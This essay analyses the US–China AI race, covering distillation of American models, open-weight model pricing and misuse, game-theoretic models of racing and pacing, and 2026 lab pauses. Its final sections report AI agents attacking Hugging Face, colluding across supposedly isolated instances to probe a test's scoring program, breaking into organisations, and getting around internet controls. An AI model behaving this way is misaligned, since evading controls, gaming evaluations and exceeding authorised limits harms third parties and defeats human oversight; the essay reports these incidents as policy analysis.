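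Imitation takes time, however. A lab that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, while the rival went on improving. Imitators also have to run many experiments to find out what works. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would make little sense if they could simply copy their rivals.

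Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, as Yao presumably did when he left OpenAI for Tencent. Ideas also spread through gossip, including at San Francisco house parties, according to ChinaTalk. Researchers move from China to the US too, where AI labs pay more. Epoch puts junior research pay at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China, and 80,000 Hours reports that more of them are staying to work in the country. If that continues, Chinese labs will have less need to recruit from abroad.

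**Distillation** is the one channel that clearly helps a weaker lab more than a stronger one, because a lab at the frontier has no better model to copy. DeepSeek trained smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen on the answers of its own model R1, which uses 37 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) at a time. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA, against R1's 72%, and 94% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%. The version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34% on GPQA, so a model can be too small to gain much of the larger model's ability.

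Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, takes surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But to reason well across many kinds of task, a model usually also needs reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error. A Chinese lab has to build the practice environments and pay for that training itself. Developers can also buy training environments and specialised datasets that American labs have already used, which ChinaTalk counts as another form of drafting behind those labs.

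### The accusations and the Chinese reply

American accusations became more official during 2026. In February, the same month as Anthropic's complaint against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, OpenAI sent a memo to a House committee. According to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee in April, the memo accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to extract capabilities. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar charge. He claimed only that distilled models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", as quoted by ASIS International. His claim is consistent with the difference between results on public and private tests.

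In a joint advisory on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the companies allegedly spread their requests across cloud platforms and resellers to avoid detection, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' strongest claim, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy.

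China's embassy in Washington called accusations that Moonshot had used distillation and restricted American chips "entirely unfounded" and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. The Global Times article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) credits the "China team" and national self-reliance for Kimi K3.

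Chinese labs have very probably distilled American models on a large scale. Several American companies and agencies have described it, and Anthropic cites an article in Chinese state-owned media that called distillation a "back door" on which Chinese labs depend. It seems less likely that distillation is the core of these labs' work, since Epoch's evidence suggests that they spend heavily on experiments and still have to do their own reinforcement learning. American labs also have a commercial interest in blaming their rivals' success on theft. The Chinese government may know what the companies are doing without directing it.

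American labs have tried to stop the practice, so far without much success. A House report found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries after the labs tightened their rules. An article in Just Security argues that companies' own defences won't deter Chinese labs and that the government should act.

### What Chinese labs have invented

DeepSeek's best-known inventions save compute or memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses the record a model keeps of the text it has already processed, so the model needs less memory for each user. The usual method of reinforcement learning used a second large model to estimate how good an answer to expect. Group relative policy optimisation saves compute and memory by removing that second model. Instead, the model being trained answers the same question several times, and each answer is rewarded according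 to how far it beats the group's average.

Meituan, best known for food delivery, says it trained LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, entirely on Chinese chips. Gordon reports that the model performed about as well as models OpenAI and Anthropic released in February. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese labs depend less on American chips than they did in 2025.

American developers use some of these advances. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, notes that techniques from Chinese labs have become central to the design of American models. But the largest changes of the past decade, including the Transformer, scaling and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Epoch and Anthropic both doubt that labs with little compute will find new methods faster than labs with plenty.

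### How much of the progress is borrowed

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese labs. According to Heffernan's summary, America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is about six and a half months, and the institute attributes the difference to distillation. ChinaTalk gives almost the same figures but attributes the difference to all kinds of drafting.

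This agrees reasonably well with Epoch's guess that distillation makes a weaker lab's compute several times more effective. Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last one, so the lag should be proportional to the logarithm of the compute gap. A fourfold gain in efficiency would turn a sixteenfold gap into a fourfold one, which would halve the lag because log 4 is half of log 16.

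But the result depends heavily on the size of the compute gap. If America's advantage were only eightfold, as Epoch's count of all AI chips suggests, the same rule would predict a lead of just under ten months without distillation. Distillation would then account for about three months, rather than six and a half. The eightfold ratio covers every use of chips, while the earlier ratio covers only training, and neither includes a reliable count of smuggled or rented hardware.

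The method also attributes to distillation anything else that makes Chinese models better than their compute would suggest, including Chinese inventions. It could also underestimate how much Chinese models depend on American ones. If Chinese labs have worse training data as well as fewer chips, their lag without distillation would be longer than 13 months.

Soon after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out, Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, shared a rough estimate of how much each source had contributed to the model's capabilities. *America First* took his breakdown as a sign that slowing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere. But it said it was unclear how confident Leech would be in the numbers, and it called the whole argument speculative and not very well grounded in evidence. Only Moonshot knows what went into K3, and even Moonshot would have trouble saying how good the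 model would have been without the outputs of American models.

It is reasonable to believe that American models save Chinese labs several months, but no exact figure is reliable. Chinese progress would continue even if American progress stopped, since labs such as DeepSeek also look for their own new methods.

### How open weights spread capabilities

Chinese labs also pass capabilities on to everyone else by releasing open-weight models. American companies can monitor how people use their closed models, block dangerous requests and ban users. Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't do any of this, and users can remove any refusals the developer trained into it.

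The refusals were often weak. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop working exploits step by step. Kimi K3 attempted everything the British and American testers asked, and it completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of ten attempts. That network had no active defenders, so K3 might not be able to do the same to a well-protected company. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for six releases at about $1,000 each.

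Defenders can also use China's open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. A critic in the article replies that attackers adapt much faster than organizations such as hospitals.

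UK AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model. By its figures, they have four to seven months. That period would shrink if Chinese labs caught up, and defenders would find it harder to use if American labs withheld their best models from them as well as from attackers.

### Cheap models and American revenue

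In mid-July, Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models. In one week that month, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American companies used there.

Price explains much of this. Gordon compared what developers charged for a million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words:

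| Model | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | $50 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | $15 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | $4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 |

A model that needs more tokens to finish a job loses some of this advantage, so cost per task is a better comparison. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site. The job cost $48.99 with Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. But it cost only $4.35 with OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so much of the difference is between premium and budget models rather than between American and Chinese ones. CAISI found a similar pattern when it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven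 benchmarks, but the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Some American companies have saved money by switching to Chinese models. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up whose agents automate business tasks, cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder, Ben Cera, said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem. Coinbase halved its AI spending partly by sending more work to Kimi and GLM, and DoorDash uses Kimi for its simpler coding tasks.

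OpenRouter's rankings exaggerate the shift, because most people who use Claude don't buy it there. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, to the general public in May 2025. That is about six times what Rhodium estimated for all Chinese models together. Customers were adopting cheap Chinese models while also spending far more on expensive American ones, which was possible because the whole market was growing so fast.

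Revenue also understates the competition. Anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, so Anthropic loses a sale when a customer switches to a downloaded Chinese model, even if Moonshot or Z.ai earns nothing. Fireworks, an American host of open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. An investor told Axios that open models might eventually answer 95% of companies' queries, leaving 5% for OpenAI and Anthropic. That 5% could still be the most valuable part, but only while American models are clearly better at hard problems, which gives American labs a commercial reason to keep improving their models quickly.

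This competition doesn't depend on China wanting AGI. Xiaomi, which makes phones, can profit from good, cheap models without believing in AGI. Even if every Chinese founder gave up on AGI, American labs would still face competitors who sell routine coding at a small fraction of American prices.

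## What theories of technology races predict

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help predict whether competitors will hold back together, but only if we know what each stands to gain or lose. Theorists disagree about AI races largely because they assume different gains and losses.

### Two labs, two games

Imagine two labs that must each decide whether to pace or race. The table shows what one lab scores in each case.

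| | The other lab paces | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab paces | 3 | 0 |
| This lab races | 4 | 1 |

A lab scores one point more by racing than by pacing, whatever the other lab does. Both labs therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios in July described the position of American labs. Trust alone can't solve it, because a lab that was certain its rival would pace would still get 4 by racing and only 3 by pacing.

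Now suppose that a lab racing alone gets only 2, because a system that nobody can control harms its builder too. Each lab then does best by matching its rival, racing if the rival races and pacing if the rival paces. Theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. If a lab thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, then pacing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so pacing is better whenever *p* is more than one half. Reassuring each lab that the other will pace can therefore be enough to stop a race in a stag hunt, whereas stopping one in a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the scores, for example by penalizing racing.

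Coordination requires both labs to see the danger. Suppose an American lab expects a payoff of 2 from racing alone, which is less than it would get if both labs held back, and a Chinese lab expects 4, which is more. The Chinese lab will race whatever the American lab does. If the American lab realises this, it will race too, because it gets 1 if both race and 0 if only the Chinese lab does. So coordination depends on what Chinese leaders and founders believe about the dangers of AGI as well as on how much they want it.

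Much of the dispute about China is over which scores are right. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The first expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all the others, so it would score racing alone at 4 or much higher. The second expects people to lose control of superintelligence whoever builds it, so it would score racing alone at 2 or far lower. The third expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the balance of power. This group sees coming second as disappointing but not disastrous, so it has less to fear from a rival that races but also less reason to slow down. China's official plans, which set targets for adoption, fit this view best.

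### Who bears the cost of a catastrophe?

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competition between states is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's weighted by the intensity of the rivalry. A state that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure by this measure, so both states cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for catastrophe, so caution can only lower a state's measured security. The paper justifies putting capability before safety on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and loss of control a future one. That claim became harder to believe in July, five months after the paper appeared, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

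*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a better argument for pessimism. It models a race with a large prize for the winner and a catastrophe that would hurt every player equally. A player suffers the same harm from the catastrophe whether it wins or loses, so the harm cancels out when it decides whether to race. A lab therefore gains no safety by letting a rival go first if the rival's runaway system would ruin it as surely as its own.

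In the two-lab game, if an uncontrolled system takes two points from the lab that built it, it should presumably also take two from the lab that held back, lowering that lab's score from 0 to −2. Mutual pacing is still stable, but each lab now has to be more than 75% sure that the other will hold back, instead of 50%. The risk of a shared catastrophe gives both labs a reason to agree, but it also makes each more afraid of being the only one to keep the agreement.

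However, the harm from a catastrophe drops out of a lab's decision entirely only if somebody will build the dangerous system anyway. If one lab's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely, perhaps because its rival then slows down too, the lab has a reason to hold back.

### When rivals can watch each other

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. According to the summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each firm has a capability level, defined as the speed at which it could develop transformative AI if it took no precautions. The first firm to develop the AI wins, but risks disaster if it has built it unsafely. Any firm can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions, which encourages its competitors to do the same.

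Each firm in this model decides only once, so it can't slow down, see whether the others follow, and speed up again if they don't. The model therefore suits a secret race better than one in which labs announce their delays and release new AI systems every few months.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could happen at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

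Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single number, λ, which is the constant rate of disaster that would reduce a racing firm's expected profits by the same amount. They then look for equilibria, or patterns of behaviour that neither firm can improve on by changing course alone:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain pacing. This threshold is the growth in profits that both give up by pacing together, so below it even joint restraint isn't worth the cost.
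- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Here a firm that is ahead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.
- Between these thresholds, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt.

In one example, λ is 0.9, and α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. A firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up, so slowing down alone lowers its payoff by about 1.5%. Two firms that start level and pace forever would get 0.4 each. Both would do much better by pacing together, but neither can get the other to pace by slowing down first.

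The danger in this model depends only on the firm in front, so the follower cannot reduce it alone, and the leader can do so only until the follower catches up. In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the follower keeps racing until it draws level, and then both pace, so the leader gives up its lead to get cooperation. This equilibrium therefore doesn't produce the outcome some American officials want, in which China slows down while America stays ahead.

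Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain. When firms can see only each other's released models, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range of risk, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay between building a model and releasing it is short enough.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but that would require large assumptions. The firms in their model have the same top speed, learn nothing from each other's work, and know how dangerous racing is. If Washington thought λ was 2 and Beijing thought it was 0.1, no single part of their analysis would describe both.

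*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three ranges in a simpler game, where a player who cuts corners risks losing its own winnings. If players must always be safe or always be unsafe, mutual safety is stable only once this risk reaches about 52%, and mutual unsafety remains stable until it passes 92%. These figures depend on prizes that the designers chose, so they don't apply to real labs, but they show that even a severe risk may not deter anyone when the prize is large. The finding in the paper's title also suggests that a follower may be harder to restrain than a leader.

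### A rival outside the agreement

A simple formula illustrates what would determine how long the American lead lasted if the American labs managed to coordinate their pace while Chinese labs, which have promised nothing, carried on. It is not a forecast. It extends the earlier calculation by including spillover, the part of a follower's progress that comes from the leader's work.

Let the lead be *L* months and the American pace *s*, where 1 is normal. Let *c* be the pace at which Chinese labs would advance if they relied only on their own work, and *d* the share of their progress that depends on American work. That share moves at the American pace and the rest at their own, so their actual pace is (1 − *d*)*c* + *ds*. Subtracting the American pace shows that they close the gap at a rate of (1 − *d*)(*c* − *s*), so the lead lasts

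*L* / ((1 − *d*)(*c* − *s*)) months,

provided that *c* is greater than *s*. If it isn't, Chinese labs never catch up.

With a lead of eight months and American labs at half speed, the results are:

| Chinese pace without spillover (*c*) | Spillover (*d*) | Months until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 1.2 | 0 | About 11 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | About 23 |
| 0.8 | 0 | About 27 |

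An eight-month lead is at the top of the range that the best tests support, and nobody has a reliable figure for spillover. *America First* suggests trying to measure spillover by working out how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. This would be worth doing because, as the table shows, a spillover of one half doubles the life of the lead.

The formula assumes that spillover stays constant, but spillover would probably fall as Chinese labs caught up and had less to copy. If *d* were 0.5 while Chinese labs closed the first four months of the gap and zero after that, the lead would last 24 months instead of 32, and they would close the last four months of the gap twice as fast as the first four.

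The formula also assumes that Chinese labs don't react. They might speed up if they saw a chance to overtake, or if Beijing released the Nvidia chips it has kept in Hong Kong, but they might slow down if American restraint convinced them that the danger was real. The games in the previous sections model such reactions.

Finally, the formula assumes that every month of progress is equal and that all American labs slow by the same amount. Recursive self-improvement could invalidate the first assumption by making a month's lead worth far more than it is now. A single American lab could invalidate the second by cheating, though that lab would then take the lead, not a Chinese one.

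*America First* also points out that American labs could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal research as much. Chinese labs would then have less to copy while America kept its lead. But slower releases would do little to reduce the dangers of AI that labs use internally to build its successors. Fudenberg and Koh's result also suggests that hiding progress would make it harder to persuade others to slow down.

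### The case for keeping a lead

The best argument for staying ahead is that a lead gives the leader time to be cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in an influential series of essays in June 2024. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes him as wanting America to compete fiercely so that it could later "cash in" part of its lead, for example by doing extra safety work while AI was improving fastest.

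The formula implies that if Chinese labs keep to their normal pace, American labs can give up *L* / (1 − *d*) months of progress before losing their lead, however they spread the slowdown. Without spillover (*d* = 0), an eight-month lead would let them stop completely for eight months or run at half speed for 16. Labs that are level with their rivals can't slow down without falling behind.

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. An eight-month lead would provide one year only if at least a third of Chinese progress depended on American work, and two years only if at least two-thirds did. Either way, America would have used up its entire lead. Amodei wants to slow down without letting China catch up, so he would have less time than this.

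Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that whoever reached recursive self-improvement first, even by a little, would pull away from everyone else. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months could be decisive" for this reason. He also hoped that once it was clear America would win, it could offer to share the benefits with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted limits on the technology.

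If this is right, falling behind at the wrong moment could be permanent, and the objection to slowing down is much stronger than a count of months suggests. The leader would also always have a reason to put off using its lead to slow down, because the lead would be most valuable when caution was most needed.

We can partly check one prediction of this kind. Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic pitch deck saying that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Chinese labs mostly stayed within eight months of the frontier, so there was no runaway lead by mid-2026. But the gap seems to have grown since then, and AI isn't yet doing most of the research, so the prediction could still come true.

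A lead might also be less decisive than Aschenbrenner thought. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Getting far enough ahead would be difficult, partly because a well-resourced state could probably steal a model from any of today's labs, which would immediately erase the lead.

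Rendall and colleagues question the political assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's plan. It requires America to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then to care enough about safety to spend its lead on it. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in America. The objection about safety has lost some of its force since labs began voluntarily delaying models, but a lab choosing to delay a model is very different from a government being willing to let its lead shrink.

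### Would winning be worth it?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the usual reason for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argues that this assumption undermines the case for racing. They argue that superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in power, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. But a nuclear-armed rival that saw this coming would have reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it.

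Katzke and Futerman conclude that superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt, in which states would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they expect others to. This is a strong argument against racing for military dominance, but it doesn't apply to more modest aims. A company doesn't have to believe in a decisive advantage to want to sell a better coding agent, and Katzke and Futerman accept that America could seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence.

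Their hope for an agreement rests on a weaker premise, that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI because it would stand apart from the rest of the economy. This might be true of a secret government programme, but the labs closest to superintelligence are companies that sell their models to millions of customers and can use the same chips to serve users or train the next model.

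Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by changing the scores in the two-lab game. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab gets 2 if both race, and reduce this to 1 because racing increases the risk of catastrophes such as AI takeover and nuclear war. They then cut the lone racer's score from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and raise the score for mutual pacing from 3 to 5, because cooperation and deterrence could make AI much safer. The result is a stag hunt in which a lab does better by pacing if the chance that its rival will also pace is more than one in three.

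They warn against giving much weight to the exact numbers, but the order of the steps shows which assumptions change the result. Their long list of catastrophes lowers the score only when both labs race, so a lab still does better by racing whatever its rival does. The best choice changes when they doubt the prize and expect cooperation to work. A critic who thinks China would cheat will reject the assumption that cooperation would work. Their case would be stronger if they also lowered the score for racing alone, since a lone racer can lose control too. If the winner can't dominate the loser, they should also raise the loser's score above zero.

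These theories don't cover whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race no matter what. They treat that case as unrealistic, because racing makes an opponent more likely to race and holding back makes it less likely. This assumption is plausible for governments. If Beijing concluded that Washington was racing for dominance, it could concentrate its chips and researchers in one national project, which would raise *c* in the formula. The assumption is less plausible for Chinese companies, whose reasons for building AGI mostly have little to do with America. American restraint might therefore help prevent a Chinese state race but do little to slow DeepSeek or Moonshot.

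Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues against the idea that countries should give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that leads don't last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Percentages like these are a poor measure of the gap, but a lead of several months is still short compared with the time it takes to repair a weakened system of regulation. He also argues that good regulation often helps innovation, as he thinks environmental standards did for electric cars. Even if he is right, this doesn't help the case for pacing, which aims to slow development down.

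Abiri's third argument is that racing without rules makes a country less secure, because it spreads tools for disinformation and bioweapons and pushes developers to deploy AGI they can't control. This argument works even if China never agrees to anything, because some safeguards would still protect Americans from American AI. Those safeguards may slow development only slightly. The argument is less convincing for a long slowdown, because the delay would be much greater.

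Rendall and colleagues suggest that in any of these games, it would make sense for countries to share what they learn about keeping AI under control, because none of them benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, America gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety is not always so easy to separate from capabilities, since a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful. But sharing safety research doesn't require either side to trust the other to slow down.

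### Deterrence

Where trust is scarce, threats might replace it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disrupt the project, first through covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. With that threat in place, nobody would gain by racing. In the two-lab game, the threat lowers the lone racer's score even if the lab doesn't fear its own system.

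The three also explain why fear alone may not stop a race. They warn, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". People who think this way will keep racing even after they accept that the danger is real, unless they also face punishment for racing.

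MAIM has serious weaknesses. Attacks on data centres wouldn't stop better algorithms and chips from spreading, and these could eventually let a state train dangerous systems without large, visible sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow progress for a while but not halt it permanently. If labs became better at resisting hackers, deterrence would depend more on the threat of missile strikes, and a mistaken report about a rival's project could start a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, though they think one might take the risk if it saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

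Deterrence also works only if each government believes the other would attack its AI projects. Beijing would threaten an American project only if it thought that superintelligence was close and would be decisive, and there is little public evidence that China's leaders think so. If they see AI mainly as a way to modernise the economy, American labs have little reason to fear Chinese sabotage. Beijing would also have trouble understanding why Washington would risk a war over a Chinese data centre.

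## What American labs did to slow down in 2026

Anthropic gave up a promise to pause in February, but in November it delayed its next model even though no rival had agreed to wait. In between, American labs stopped parts of their work several times while Chinese labs were a few months behind them. The year was therefore a rough test of whether American labs will hold back while China competes.

### From a promise to real pauses

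Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. People make the same argument against slowing down when they cite competition from China, but here the competitor could also be American.

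In June Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic called for an option to slow down, on condition that labs in several countries did so together. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a developer recalls dismissing the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. He may be right, but the condition makes sense if the labs are in a stag hunt, where each benefits from slowing down only if the others do too. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which employees of AI companies published in July, started from the same problem.

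Work stopped because of a series of accidents. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They were apparently trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations since April, during tests it had set up wrongly.

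Both companies then suspended some training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

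| Lab | What it stopped | Length | Stated cause | Did rivals match it? | Did it cite China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic paused some training after its own break-ins | Not as a reason |
| Anthropic, August | External hacking evaluations, riskier training environments | Several weeks | Its models' break-ins | OpenAI paused some training after its own attack | Not as a reason |
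| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Not stated | Agents getting past controls | No sign of it | Not as a reason |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Improving security and alignment | No sign of it | Only to show what the delay cost |

The two August pauses overlapped, but each lab was repairing its own failures, so they are weak evidence that either lab paused because the other did. They do show that a lab can pause when its own systems misbehave, despite competition with China.

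OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure, but shelving a model suggests the loss was more than token. Anthropic, another American lab, was probably the first to benefit. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the agent got past OpenAI's controls.

### How far Amodei would go

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to act as agents or seriously deceive anyone, and researchers would have learned little from studying them. He considers today's models an "almost endless gold mine" of evidence about what can go wrong. Under his plan, companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

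The plan has three steps, which can overlap. Labs would first give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, so the evaluators can check whether the labs keep their safety commitments. Labs in democracies would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

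*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects would otherwise pull ahead. Amodei warns that the Chinese projects might then take the alignment risks that American labs are trying to avoid, or might avoid disaster and enable China to dominate democracies militarily.

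In November he said American labs were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. That lead is probably too short to allow the extra year or two he hopes for.

Amodei therefore wants to increase the lead as well. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting to keep it "as large as possible" by withholding advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and preventing unauthorised distillation. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also asked Washington to stop sales of chipmaking equipment and to act against Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. The export rule of 16 November gave him much of what he wanted on remote access. In his second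 essay he supported three chip bills, which thezvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* criticises Amodei for asking America to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The column relies on a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. In this model, losing control of AI can cost more than winning is worth, and the players don't know whether there is a prize at all. Four situations can result:

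- **Safe Harmony:** both players pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it.

The columnist thinks Amodei assumes Subversion. In the model, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse, and cutting its chip supply does not change how it sees catastrophe. Yet Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

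American labs can slow down and still keep their lead if chip controls slow Chinese labs enough. But the columnist is right about the politics, because chip controls do nothing to convince Chinese leaders that AI is dangerous, and Beijing treated the essay as a plan for containment. Amodei's export policy makes it safer for American labs to slow down together, but it also makes an agreement with China harder to reach.

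### Washington's response

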